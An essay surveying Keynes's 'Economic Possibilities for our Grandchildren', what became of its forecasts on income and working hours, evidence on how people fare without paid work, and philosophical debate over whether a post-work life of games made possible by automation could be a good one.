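# Keynes's leisure problem and the debate over meaning after AI

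## What did Keynes think would be hard about not having to work?

The leisure problem is the question of how people can occupy themselves and live well once they no longer need to work for a living. The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1883–1946) gave it its best-known statement in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). This short essay predicted that growth would nearly end the struggle for the necessities of life, which Keynes called the economic problem, within a century. Humanity would then face its "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom. Economists have mostly discussed the essay's prediction of a fifteen-hour working week, which has not come true. Philosophers have recently returned to the leisure problem because artificial intelligence might remove the need for work, which growth has not done so far. John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) and Nick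 Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) are two book-length attempts at an answer.

Keynes first gave the piece as a talk in 1928, to audiences that included the Essay Society of Winchester College, a boys' school, and the Political Economy Club at Cambridge. He expanded it into a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, and the *Nation and Athenaeum* printed it in two parts that October. The slump had begun by then, and Keynes wanted to persuade readers that it would pass. He called unemployment from labour-saving methods "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and took the world of 2030 as his subject.

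### From compound interest to a loss of purpose

Keynes began by observing that ordinary living standards had changed little between 2000 BC and about 1700. Then capital began to accumulate, and invention followed. To illustrate compound growth, he said that the £40,000 Elizabeth I invested from Francis Drake's plunder of 1580, growing at 3¼ per cent a year, would have reached £4 billion by 1930, the value of all Britain's foreign investments. (He rounded up; at exactly 3¼ per cent, the total is about £2.9 billion.) For the century ahead, he supposed that capital would grow by 2 per cent a year and technical efficiency by more than 1 per cent. Barring major wars and a large rise in population, people in the "progressive countries" would be four to eight times better off.

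Eightfold growth in a century needs only about 2.1 per cent a year, and fourfold growth about 1.4. If working hours also fall, income per hour must grow faster than total income. Suppose, for illustration, that the working week of 1930 was 45 hours. For a worker's income to rise eightfold while the week falls to 15 hours, each hour must yield 8 × 45/15 = 24 times as much, which takes growth of about 3.2 per cent a year. Benjamin Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, puts the full-time American week of 1930 at 47 hours, which raises the multiple to about 25.

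To judge whether eight times as much would be enough, Keynes divided needs into absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative needs, which we feel only if meeting them lifts us above other people. Relative needs may be insatiable, since the standard rises with everyone's income. But he thought absolute needs could be met to the point where we "prefer to devote our further energies to non-economic purposes", and he concluded that the economic problem is not permanent. The weakest step in his argument is that he set relative needs aside without asking how much of people's spending they account for.

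Keynes thought evolution had fitted human beings, "with all our impulses and deepest instincts", for solving the economic problem. If that problem is solved, he wrote, mankind "will be deprived of its traditional purpose". He dreaded ordinary people having to give up, in a few decades, habits bred into them over countless generations, and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown.

Keynes's evidence was anecdotal. He wrote that the wives of well-to-do men in England and the United States were already breaking down because wealth had taken away their customary tasks. Without the spur of necessity, they did not find cooking and mending amusing enough, but they had found nothing more amusing. By contrast, a charwoman, a woman who cleaned for pay, looked forward to idleness. In the epitaph she wrote for herself, she told her friends not to mourn, because she was going to do nothing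 for ever and ever. She expected music in heaven but would take no part in the singing. Keynes answered that life would be tolerable only for those who did take part, "and how few of us can sing!" He called the rich of his day "our advance guard" in the promised land and thought most of them had "failed disastrously".

None of these cases shows the effect of not working on its own. The rich who failed had an independent income but, in Keynes's words, "no associations or duties or ties". The wives had lost a recognised role along with their chores, which had never been paid. Idleness, isolation and lack of social standing are mixed together in these cases, and the right remedy depends on which of them causes the harm.

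Keynes's immediate remedy was a modest palliative. He thought the "old Adam" in us would want some work for ages to come, so people should share what was left as widely as possible. Working three hours a day, fifteen hours a week, "may put off the problem for a great while". Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, which borrows Keynes's title, argues that Keynes never meant fifteen hours to be the general norm by 2030, and Keynes's wording supports this reading. Still, Keynes did expect the economic problem to be solved or within sight of solution by then, which is hard to reconcile with most people working a forty-hour week because they need the money.

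Keynes looked to a change in morals for a lasting cure. Once society no longer depended on accumulating wealth, people could recognize that loving money as a possession, rather than for what it buys, was "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He saw behind this love of money a broader habit he called purposiveness, which meant caring more about the remote results of our actions than about their own quality or immediate effects. In his example, the purposive man loves his cat's kittens rather than the cat, or really the kittens' kittens, and so on without end. In the same passage, Keynes linked Jews with both the promise of immortality and the love of compound interest, a remark that Bibow calls antisemitic.

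Keynes did not expect abundance to be enough for a good life, because someone who values each act only for what it leads to is at a loss when it need not lead to anything. He admired people "capable of taking direct enjoyment in things", and thought the rest of us had been trained too long "to strive and not to enjoy".

Some economists in Pecchi and Piga's collection *Revisiting Keynes* (2008) defend striving for the future. Richard Freeman argues that a world facing climate change hardly suffers from thinking too much about the future, and Jean-Paul Fitoussi argues that such thinking can lead to altruism between generations. These are fair objections to Keynes's joke about the cat, but they do less to weaken his argument, since he allowed that it would remain reasonable to be "economically purposive for others" after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself.

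### What happened to income and hours

Keynes's income forecast has held up well: Friedman found American output per head on course for the full eightfold rise by 2029. In *The 15-Hour Week*, Nicholas Crafts (2022) agrees with the usual view that Keynes's forecast of working hours will fail, though he thinks the working week is the wrong measure. Two newer projects estimate working hours worldwide. *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) covers 160 countries, mainly using household surveys by national statistical offices. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) goes back to 1800.

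| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average working week, United States | 69 hours (1830), 47 (1930) | just under 39 (1970), 38.5 (2012) | Friedman |
| Hours a year, British men in work | 2,500 (1931) | 1,840 (2011) | Crafts |
| Weekly hours per American aged 20–59, with or without a job | about 30 (1900) | about 30 (2026) | Gethin and Saez |
| Hours a year per worker, world | about 3,200 (1800) | about 2,100 (2025) | Andreescu and colleagues |
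| Expected retirement, British man aged 20 | 4.7 years (1931) | 16.4 years (2011) | Crafts |

A fifteen-hour week would be 780 hours a year, so British men in 2011 were still working more than twice that.

The American figure stayed flat at 30 hours because women's paid hours rose as men's fell. Unpaid work moved the other way. In the estimates Crafts reports for Americans aged 25 to 54, men's paid work fell from 44.7 hours a week in 1930 to 40.1 in 1970, while their home production rose from 5.8 to 12.0. Women's paid work rose from 10.1 to 15.7 hours, and their home production fell from 45.9 to 39.1. Men's total rose from 50.5 to 52.1 hours and women's fell from 56.0 to 54.8, so people had about as much to do in 1970 as in 1930, even though the working week had shrunk.

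The result is different when hours are counted over a lifetime. Crafts estimates that a British man of 20 could expect 169,000 waking hours of leisure and home production in 1931 and 268,000 in 2011, a rise of 58 per cent. Crafts also reconstructs what Keynes might have predicted, assuming a 780-hour working year, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that demographers forecast in the 1930s. This gives a rise of 53 per cent, slightly less than the actual one. But nearly three quarters of the actual gain comes from living longer. Expected lifetime hours of paid work fell only from 106,000 to 79,000, compared with 35,000 in the reconstruction. Some of the gain is also housework. Leisure alone rose by 42 per cent, compared with 56.5 per cent in the reconstruction.

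Andreescu and colleagues report that world output per hour has risen roughly 24-fold since 1800, while hours per worker have fallen by about a third. Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week implied a fall of two thirds.

### Why the leisure did not arrive

Keynes's idea of relative needs offers one explanation. Robert Frank, writing in Pecchi and Piga's collection, thinks Keynes defined these needs too narrowly. Most people buy a car because it is quiet and handles well, rather than to outdo the neighbours, but they judge those qualities against other cars. A five-year-old Saab that bores its owner would have astonished a driver in 1935. If quality is relative, nearly every good has a relative side and no income is ever quite enough. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, in the same volume, add that people grow used to what they own and that inventors keep offering more, with medical treatment the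 clearest case of unlimited demand. Friedman points to goods such as the telephone, which was a luxury when few people had one and became a necessity once everyone did.

Rivalry, habit and invention are good reasons for people to go on wanting income, but they do not explain why working hours stopped falling after 1970. All three were present between 1830 and 1970, while Americans cut thirty hours from the working week. Friedman therefore puts most weight on unequal income gains. Real median family income in the United States grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 per cent a year from then to 2012, so most families never received the increase that was supposed to make shorter hours affordable.

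The dates fit, but unequal gains are unlikely to be the full explanation. When Gethin and Saez count women's paid work, they find no long decline in hours before the 1970s that stagnant incomes could have interrupted. The people who gained most also did not use their gains to work less. Freeman notes in Pecchi and Piga's collection that high earners in the United States now work longer than low earners, the reverse of the old pattern. Crafts reports a similar reversal among British men. In 1974 the highly educated did 320 minutes of paid work a day and the least educated did 356, but by 2014 the figures were 332 and 318. Freeman thinks inequality also lengthens hours in another way, because a wider pay gap between those who win promotion and those who miss it makes an extra hour at the office worth more.

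He also thinks Keynes underrated how much people like work. Workplaces are where people meet, and by his figures some 40 to 60 per cent of American workers have dated someone from the office. Jobs have also become more pleasant. According to Friedman, more than a third of American workers are now professionals or managers, compared with less than 5 per cent in 1870. But he doubts that this explains why working hours stopped falling, because the move out of farms and factories was well under way long before the 1970s. A liking for work also doesn't easily explain the gap Freeman reported in 2008, when employed Americans worked about 30 per cent more hours a year than the French or the Germans.

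Institutions explain differences of that kind better. Gethin and Saez find that once they take schooling and pension coverage into account, national income no longer predicts how much the young and the old work, and they credit working-time rules for much of the fall in hours in the richest countries. Andreescu and colleagues date the main reduction to 1860–1980, when trade unions and labour parties grew strong. These are correlations, and growth may be acting through the institutions, since a country has to be fairly rich to pay for schools and pensions. Pensions can also both reduce and increase working hours. A British man of 65 could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and 18.3 in 2011, so he needed about 1.6 times the savings, and Crafts argues that people keep up long hours in middle age partly to pay for leisure at the end of life.

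### Why the failed forecast leaves the problem standing

Keynes's forecast was about what people would choose to do with higher wages. The leisure problem is whether people could live well if they did not need to work. Long working hours mean that most people still need to work, but this is not evidence about whether they could live well if they didn't.

Frank concludes that Keynes "needn't have fretted" about empty days, because the demand for quality has no limit. That follows only if making better things takes human work. If machines made them, people would have nothing they needed to do, even though they still wanted more.

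Becker and Rayo's criticism, also in Pecchi and Piga's collection, depends on a similar assumption. They argue that the English gentlemen whom Keynes observed were a poor guide to future hours because they lived on assets. A wage earner who takes an afternoon off loses pay, and loses more as wages rise, whereas a gentleman with a private income loses nothing. This is a persuasive account of the past ninety years. But Robert Solow, another contributor, considers an economy in which production needs very little labour and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Everyone would then need a share of the capital to live on, and the gentlemen would become a good guide again. Solow thinks fair ownership has to come first, but he adds that Keynes's problem, "the content of life", would remain even after that was settled.

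Some people already don't have to work. A young British man can expect sixteen years of retirement. Researchers can measure how people fare without work, whereas Keynes had only his impressions of the idle rich.

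## How do people fare today when they do not work?

Many people share Keynes's worry. In an American poll published in December 2025, 67 per cent of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) compares that opinion with research on people who live without paid work or could afford to, including the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses. Losing a job usually does lasting harm, yet most people who choose to retire do well. This contrast helps to separate the effects of idleness, isolation and lack of standing, which Keynes's examples mixed together.

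### What losing a job does

Unhealthy or unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, so comparing people with and without work proves little. Studies of factory closures largely avoid this problem, because everyone at the plant loses their job at once. In a Danish study of closures that Chan and colleagues describe, mortality among the displaced workers was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. Few people of working age die in any given year, so the number of extra deaths was much smaller than these percentages might suggest. Denmark has a strong welfare state, so the harm may well be greater elsewhere.

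Unemployment has a much weaker effect on daily mood. Many people don't enjoy working, and the unemployed can spend those hours on leisure. In some research, this leaves their average mood about the same as that of people in work, although they are much less satisfied with their lives. However, FORRT's *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being, and Unemployment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a mixed result from American data, which varied with how researchers defined employment and measured wellbeing. If the finding holds, unemployed people can have pleasant enough days and still think their lives are going badly, a milder outcome than the nervous breakdown Keynes expected.

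### What a job gives besides pay

The best-known study of unemployment is *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (1933), in which Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described Marienthal, an Austrian town whose factory had closed in the Great Depression. They classed the unemployed as unbroken, resigned, desperate or apathetic. One woman said that the day she got back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and "not only for the money".

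Jahoda later argued that a job has five latent benefits besides pay: time structure, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and a purpose shared with others. In her view, the unemployed are harmed mainly by losing these. The psychologist David Fryer replied in 1986 that lost income causes most of the harm, because people short of money cannot plan or control their lives. If Fryer is right, people with a secure income could stop working without much harm, whereas on Jahoda's account they would still have to find the latent benefits somewhere else. The Marienthal study could not show which explanation was correct, since residents lost their jobs and their wages together and the researchers had no comparison group.

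Chan and colleagues summarise an Australian survey of unemployed people that tested both theories. Financial strain was the best predictor of low wellbeing, as Fryer would expect. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted wellbeing, but social contact and regular activity did not. Respondents answered only once, so the survey can't rule out that low spirits made them feel poorer and less useful.

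A better test gives people the same money with and without a job. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, did this in the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh, where refugees have no legal right to work. They randomly assigned 745 adults to three groups. The first group did paid survey work for two months, about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. On each working day, they walked around their part of the camp four times to record what their neighbours were doing. The second group received the same money for answering a weekly questionnaire, and the third received only a small fee.

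Compared with the third group, work raised an index of mental wellbeing by 0.21 units. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been due to chance. The share of people with depression was ten percentage points lower among the workers than in the third group. At the end, 69 per cent of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. Of these, 77 per cent would do so even if they could instead earn about $2.50 for an easier activity, roughly what the average participant had in savings at the start.

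Hussam and colleagues found that the workers felt more valuable to their families. They found little sign that companionship or serving the community explained the benefit, or that the job changed how people spent the rest of the day. They did not vary these features at random, so the findings only suggest that status mattered more than time structure. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2021, they reported that the effects were concentrated among men. The setting was also extreme, since the refugees had fled ethnic cleansing, 78 per cent of them screened positive for depression, and they spent about eight waking hours a day on leisure, including napping and sitting idle.

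A second experiment took place in Marienthal itself, where a scheme that ran from October 2020 to March 2024 guaranteed a job to every resident out of work for nine months or more. Most participants who found work joined a new social enterprise, whose work included carpentry, gardening and tailoring. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the scheme by matching 62 people in pairs and choosing at random which member of each pair would start four months early. On an index of the benefits of work, scored from 0 to 1, the early starters scored 0.68, compared with 0.57 for those still waiting. On a similar scale of wellbeing, the scores were 0.73 and 0.58. Anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

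These scores come from only about twenty people in each group, and the early starters also had about €390 a month more. Kasy and Lehner think the extra money is too little to explain such large effects, but no group received the money without the job. Financial strain is one of the six parts of their index, and it improved most. Leaving it out reduces the gap from 0.108 to about 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the other parts, especially feeling valued by friends. Jahoda and Fryer both seem to have been partly right.

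### People who had a choice

The people in these studies had not chosen to be without work. Lottery winners can choose, and in the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85 to 89 per cent kept working. How strongly this shows that people want to work depends on how much they won. The average Swedish prize was just under $400,000 in 2026 dollars, or about $13,000 a year over thirty years, which would not replace a normal wage.

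One of the American studies is more telling. Its winners received $7.2 million on average, and those who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million, which yields $156,000 a year before tax at 3 per cent interest. A few huge jackpots can pull up an average, so the typical winner may have had much less. The two averages also imply that those who stopped working had won an average of roughly $20 million, which suggests that the size of the prize did matter. Many of the Swedish winners used their money to take unpaid leave or work shorter hours. This fits Keynes's guess that people would want to keep some work, but it doesn't show how the winners who stopped working fared.

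Retirees are the largest group living well without work. More than 90 per cent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. A study that followed people through retirement found that wellbeing barely changed for about 70 per cent, dipped and then recovered for about 25 per cent, and improved for about 5 per cent. It found no group with a lasting decline, although it included only people who lived for about eight years after retiring. However, comparisons of countries with different pension rules indicate that retiring early lowers cognitive ability. Retirees also lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, though people leaving low-status or physically demanding jobs often gain purpose.

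Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel that ill health, job loss or caring duties forced them to retire. They report worse physical and mental wellbeing than voluntary retirees, even after researchers allow for differences in health and income. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that choice matters more than work itself. They may be right, but many people who choose to retire probably already know how they want to spend their time, and those plans could be helping them as much as the choice.

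For mothers, too, preferences mattered more than having a job. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted to work fared worst, below even those who worked for the money and would have preferred to be at home. The mothers who wanted jobs were busy and needed at home, but that did not make up for the lack of a job. A job would help them, but Keynes doesn't say that his bored wives wanted jobs. The wives needed to find something they wanted to do, and freedom to choose would not have given them that.

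### How little work is enough

Keynes thought three hours of work a day would satisfy most people's need for it. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues tested how much paid work people need for their mental health. They used a survey that followed British households from 2009 to 2018, and compared each person's mental health at times when that person worked different hours. When unemployed men took a job of up to eight hours a week, their score on a 36-point scale of mental health rose by 1.11 points, compared with 1.78 for a job of 36 to 40 hours. For unemployed women, the gains were 0.93 and 1.16. One day's work a week gave men about three fifths of the full-time benefit and women about four fifths.

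There were exceptions. Men who had been out of the labour force, for example because of illness, showed no clear gain in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours a week. Women's life satisfaction rose reliably only at 20 to 24 hours. People were also not assigned to short jobs at random, so those who took them may have been the ones whom short hours suited. In a later working paper, Kamerade, Balderson and colleagues found that among employed people, job quality matters more for mental health than hours.

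Similarly small amounts of volunteering also seem to help. Among older adults, Chan and colleagues report benefits from one hour a week and little further gain beyond two. The benefits are greater when volunteers feel appreciated. Healthier and more sociable people may be more likely to volunteer, so some of the apparent benefit may not be due to volunteering.

Fifteen hours of work a week therefore looks like more than enough for many people. But if a job of one day a week brings most of the benefit and leaves six days without work, the benefit probably comes less from filling time than from being someone who has a job. That may be worth less in a society where few people have one.

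### Societies that expect work

The experience of people who go straight from unemployment to retirement shows how much status matters. In a German study, their life satisfaction rose when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent as people passed the early retirement age. Relief at no longer having to look for a job may explain part of these improvements. Still, Chan and colleagues report that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or many people nearby are unemployed too, and more in countries where people are more strongly expected to work.

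The main limit of this evidence is that all these people live in societies that expect healthy adults to have a job. Studies of the unemployed therefore probably exaggerate how much people would suffer if hardly anyone worked. Studies of retirees may understate it, because retirees have careers to look back on and others think they have earned their rest, advantages that people who had never worked would lack.

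Aristocrats are a rare example of people whom nobody expected to work for a living. Collier (2026), in *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, uses them to answer the economist Alex Imas, who expects jobs to survive in a "relational sector" where customers want to deal with a human. She fears that such forecasts are right. At Versailles, the duc de Saint-Simon spent most of his life arguing about rank, including which families could use a certain heraldic emblem. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there. Collier finds the same gossip and scheming in Catherine the Great's memoirs of the Russian court.

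Unlike the idle rich whom Keynes described, Collier's courtiers had plenty of ties. Their company, rank and full days gave them much of what Jahoda thought a job provides, yet Collier still finds their lives petty. If Collier is right, the latent benefits of work are not enough for a good life. But memoirs of court life are weak evidence about a whole class, and they don't measure how content anyone was. The courtiers also still competed for land and well-paid posts, which came through personal connections, so their intrigues may have had more to do with that system than with the absence of work.

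### A guaranteed job or a basic income

If work became scarce, governments could guarantee everyone a job or pay everyone a basic income. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) prefer a job guarantee. They would use the gains from AI to fund jobs in fields such as mental health support and environmental restoration, and warn that a basic income could create a "meaning vacuum". Chan and colleagues agree that income alone is not enough, because it replaces only the pay from work. The Rohingya experiment supports this view, but their review left out trials of basic income, so it did not test the policy they consider inadequate.

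Retirees are a counterexample, because their pensions give them an income without a job and most of them are satisfied with their lives. O'Neill and colleagues themselves cite retirees as people who find an identity in community, care and learning, which suggests that the vacuum is avoidable.

Chan and colleagues also worry that a basic income would make people dependent on whoever pays it. A guaranteed job carries the same risk. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector. Public employees in Arab countries report higher life satisfaction than private-sector workers, partly because they have better pay and lighter workloads. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, Gulf governments cut subsidies and often repressed the resulting protests.

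The Marienthal scheme was fairly cheap. It raised public spending on each participant by only €242 a month, to €1,092, because people with jobs claimed less in benefits. A parallel interview study, which Kasy and Lehner summarise, concluded that the good effects depended on giving people purposeful work that suited their health and circumstances. Providing such work is harder than paying a wage, and it would become harder still if machines could do most useful jobs.

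The two policies can also be combined. In a policy briefing on Marienthal, INET Oxford (2023) argues that they serve different people and purposes. Participants in the pilot could refuse the job and keep their unemployment benefits, but nobody who received an offer after the training refused. They had spent about four and a half of the previous ten years unemployed and looking for work, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what a contented retiree would choose.

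## Would people live better without work?

John Danaher, a law lecturer at Galway who writes on the philosophy of technology, argues in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) that work is bad and getting worse, that life without it would be better, and that automation can end it. He concludes that we should welcome automation, provided that everyone shares in what the machines produce. A job guarantee and a basic income, by contrast, both treat the loss of work as a harm that governments should compensate for.

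Danaher defines work as activity done for economic reward or in the hope of it. An unpaid internship counts as work under this definition, but housework in one's own home does not.

### Why people who like their jobs should still object

Spencer (2026) writes in *Envisioning the Future of Work* that post-work writers believe work under capitalism is always meaningless. Danaher's claim is weaker. He accepts that many people enjoy their jobs, but criticises the labour market as a whole.

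*The Case Against Work* (2018), an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, calls the problem one of collective action. Each worker and each employer behaves sensibly, but the combined result is bad for most workers. A carmaker saves money by outsourcing its payroll, but when every company does this, short contracts replace permanent jobs with benefits. Similarly, a student who runs a marathon partly for her CV has an advantage only until the other applicants have run one too. Nobody can fix this alone, because anyone who refuses the terms loses the job to someone who accepts them.

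Danaher describes three harms of work. First, employers have great power over their staff, especially the low paid, whom they can subject to bag searches, drug tests and unpredictable shifts. The insurer Aetna paid a bonus to workers who could prove that they slept eight hours a night. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Danaher thinks such power reduces freedom even if the employer never uses it, since workers must still keep the employer happy. Second, jobs have become less secure, partly because surveillance technology lets companies control people they don't employ. Third, work occupies people's minds outside working hours. Danaher's own contract is for 37.5 hours a week, but he feels guilty whenever he is away from his desk. He argues that happy workers should object to these harms out of concern for others, or because they could be the next to suffer.

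These are mostly complaints about how rich countries organise work, and stronger employment law could address some of them. By Pettit's test, the dependence that Chan and colleagues fear from a basic income would also reduce freedom. Danaher accepts that people who doubt his second premise might reasonably prefer to slow automation and reform work. The case for ending work therefore depends on showing that life without it would be better.

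Bertrand Russell, who proposed a four-hour working day in *In Praise of Idleness*, thought leisure would let everyone develop their minds. He credited the leisured classes with the advances of civilisation and wanted everyone to have the same leisure. Danaher finds this argument elitist and points out that Russell still judges lives by what they produce. He prefers the simpler argument that people who don't have to earn a living are free to do what they most want.

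The 2019 paper gives less attention to the premise about automation, which it assumes for the sake of argument. In an interview for Mindscape (2020), Danaher cited research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on American labour markets from 1990 to 2007. They found that each robot displaced three to six workers, and that new jobs in other industries did not make up for the loss. Danaher told the FUTURES Podcast that machines may also learn new tasks faster than people can retrain. He doesn't think the end of work is inevitable, and he uses "post-work future" to mean one in which perhaps more than half of adults do not work for a living.

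### What defenders of work say we would lose

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog (2016) identify four things people want from work besides pay: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. The list overlaps with Jahoda's latent benefits, but Gheaus and Herzog are concerned more with justice than with mental health. A person can have some of these goods without the others. A lonely gravedigger makes a social contribution without community or recognition, and the young Marx pursued excellence without either. Gheaus and Herzog call work a "privileged context" for the four goods because most people work so much that they have little time to find them elsewhere. They accept that a basic income or much shorter hours would weaken their case.

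Danaher builds on this concession in a reply for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He argues that the four goods come from activity, not from pay, and says his friends find them in sports and hobbies. In his view, work has a privileged place only because people have to do it.

This is a good reply as far as pay is concerned, but automation could also replace unpaid ways of being useful. In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns use "work" more broadly than Danaher does, to mean any activity that meets other people's needs. They argue that if machines did most of it, people could still find excellence, community and meaning elsewhere, but not a way to contribute to society. A round of golf might cheer up a depressed friend, but society does not depend on it as it depends on people raising children. Building a house for fun would not count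 either, because anyone who needed a house would have robots build it.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns still doubt that this is a reason to oppose automation. They think contribution matters because people depend on one another, so it would matter less once that dependence ended. I wouldn't conclude from this that the wish to contribute would disappear.

Tyssedal argues in *Good Work* that most people will want work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. Someone with that wish cares about the people she helps, whether or not they help her. If machines left her nothing to do for them, her wish would go unmet, but she would not be wrong to have it.

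The philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty defends work more firmly. *Post-work society as an oxymoron* argues for transforming work instead of abandoning it, and in *The case for work* (2024) he calls it a mistake to reject work because of how we now organise it. In an interview with Farsight, he says work brings together people who need each other, even when they dislike each other. He thinks the other things that have held societies together have usually been unpleasant and have excluded some people.

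Deranty has also claimed that a society in which robots did nearly everything would no longer be a human society. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns reply that this begs the question, since other things could define us as human. Deranty's historical claim is harder to dismiss, though he admits that work has also integrated people into unequal hierarchies. Part of his dispute with Danaher is about the meaning of the word "work". Deranty is willing to call gardening or chess work if it meets a real need, and Danaher's future would have plenty of both. They still disagree about whether people can live well together if nobody needs anyone else's help.

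### From merging with machines to playing games

Danaher sees a related problem in his own position. Automation could give people time for worthwhile projects but also take those projects away. Machines that could replace most workers would take over the jobs people dislike, but also scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which give many people a purpose whether or not anyone pays them. Where people stayed involved, the machines' help might make success too easy to count as an achievement.

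Danaher's first proposal, in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (online 2016, print 2017), was to integrate technology with human beings so that they could go on making a difference. Hauskeller (2017), in *John Danaher on Technological Unemployment and the Meaning of Life*, explains that this would include brain-computer interfaces and other implants. Danaher also considered a life of games, hobbies and art, but thought it "certainly looks like a more impoverished form of existence".

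Two years later Danaher recommended that life. His book *Automation and Utopia* compares a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with machines, with a "virtual utopia", in which they withdraw into worlds that technology sustains for them. He prefers the second because the technology for merging may arrive too late or never, and it carries ethical risks. If it succeeded, enhanced people might be able to compete with machines again and end up back at work. The virtual utopia needs no such breakthrough, although critics say it would take a cultural revolution. Danaher replies that people already value play and would only have to prioritize it more.

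These are reasons to think that the cyborg utopia is hard to reach or would not free people from work. They don't show that a life of games is less impoverished than Danaher thought in 2017.

Hauskeller thinks people need neither utopia. A good book can add meaning to its reader's life as well as its author's, so people could also find meaning in what machines achieve. This is true of much that people value, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to write the book. Danaher worries that people would only receive benefits and never bring any about.

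### What makes chess a game

Danaher takes his idea of a game from Bernard Suits's philosophical dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978). Wittgenstein had used "game" as his example of a word that has no strict definition, and Suits set out to supply one. He also imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need, and argued that people there would have nothing left to do but play games. In his short definition, playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The full version has three elements, and chess shows how they fit together:

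- The *prelusory goal* is the state of affairs that players try to bring about. In chess, this is a position in which the opponent's king is under attack and cannot escape.
- The *constitutive rules* rule out the efficient ways of reaching it. A player could simply pick up the pieces and arrange them in a winning position, but the rules allow one move at a time, and bishops may move only diagonally.
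- The *lusory attitude* is the players' willingness to accept these restrictions so that they can play the game.

Danaher adds a fourth condition, triviality, meaning that the game serves no higher purpose and the players know it. Checkmate doesn't feed anyone or add to human knowledge. A professional who plays for prize money is therefore working, even if she makes the same moves as an amateur. The condition also excludes pointless office jobs, because people need the wages, and religion, because believers think it matters. But the skill, the friendships and the disappointment of losing can be real even within a trivial game.

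Many crafts are already close to being games. Nobody needs a blacksmith to make a sword by hand, since machines can do it more efficiently, and the work would be a game if the blacksmith didn't hope to be paid for it. The virtual utopia could therefore include many activities that don't involve a computer.

### Craft, action and idleness

Danaher's main argument for a life of games has four steps:

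1. People can flourish by devoting themselves to a craft.
2. Economic and other practical pressures distort this kind of life, so it goes best without them.
3. A world of games removes those pressures and leaves room for mastery.
4. Such a life therefore goes best in a world of games.

For the first step, Danaher draws on Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that virtues make sense only within particular activities. Someone can be courageous as a soldier or a footballer, but not in the abstract. Almost any activity qualifies if people take it seriously, it has a place in their culture, and it isn't immoral, since even an honest torturer does not live well. A chess master who has spent years studying openings meets this standard.

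The second step is weaker. Danaher follows the sociologist Richard Sennett, who argues that the profit motive makes craftspeople sacrifice skill to mass production and that central planning replaces skill with incompetence. These are objections to profit and planning, not to making useful things, and practical demands can also help maintain a craft's standards. A carpenter learns that a joint is bad when the chair breaks. Chess doesn't depend on practical demands because its rules set the standard, but a craft that takes its standards from use would need to find new ones.

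Danaher's second argument comes from Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958), which divides human activity into labour, work and action. Labour keeps us alive, work builds a lasting world of objects, and action means doing something new among other people. Arendt ranked action highest and thought that modern life was reducing everything to labour. Danaher replies that players can invent new moves and new games in front of their peers, and that people would have more time for politics. He relies little on this argument, since it depends on accepting Arendt's ranking. The point about politics also fits his proposal awkwardly, because politics has consequences and so is not a game by his definition.

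The third argument defends idleness against Voltaire, who wrote that work saves us from boredom, vice and need, and Kant, who thought we have a duty not to waste our talents. Danaher answers first that people with a basic income have not become idle in experiments so far, though he admits that nobody can yet test this in a fully automated world. He then draws on Brian O'Connor's *Idleness* (2018) to argue that idleness may not be a vice, because idle people can choose their own way of life and are harder to manipulate when they don't need money or a job. This freedom from pressure to make an effort is attractive, but the argument from craft praises the years of disciplined effort that a chess master makes. Together, the two arguments support letting people choose between these lives more than they support games in particular.

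### Would a life of games be enough?

Danaher has several replies to his own earlier worry that such a life would be impoverished. He argues that there are many human goods and no clear ranking of the lives that combine them. He also agrees with Suits that a society with nothing left to do but play must have got rid of want and suffering, which is about as good as a society can be. Finally, he argues that people may have a duty to let machines take over some activities. If self-driving cars were safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to insist on driving, and the same could be true of medicine or research. But a world without suffering could be the best one available and still leave people with less to do that matters, and a duty to give up an activity doesn't show that we lose nothing by giving it up.

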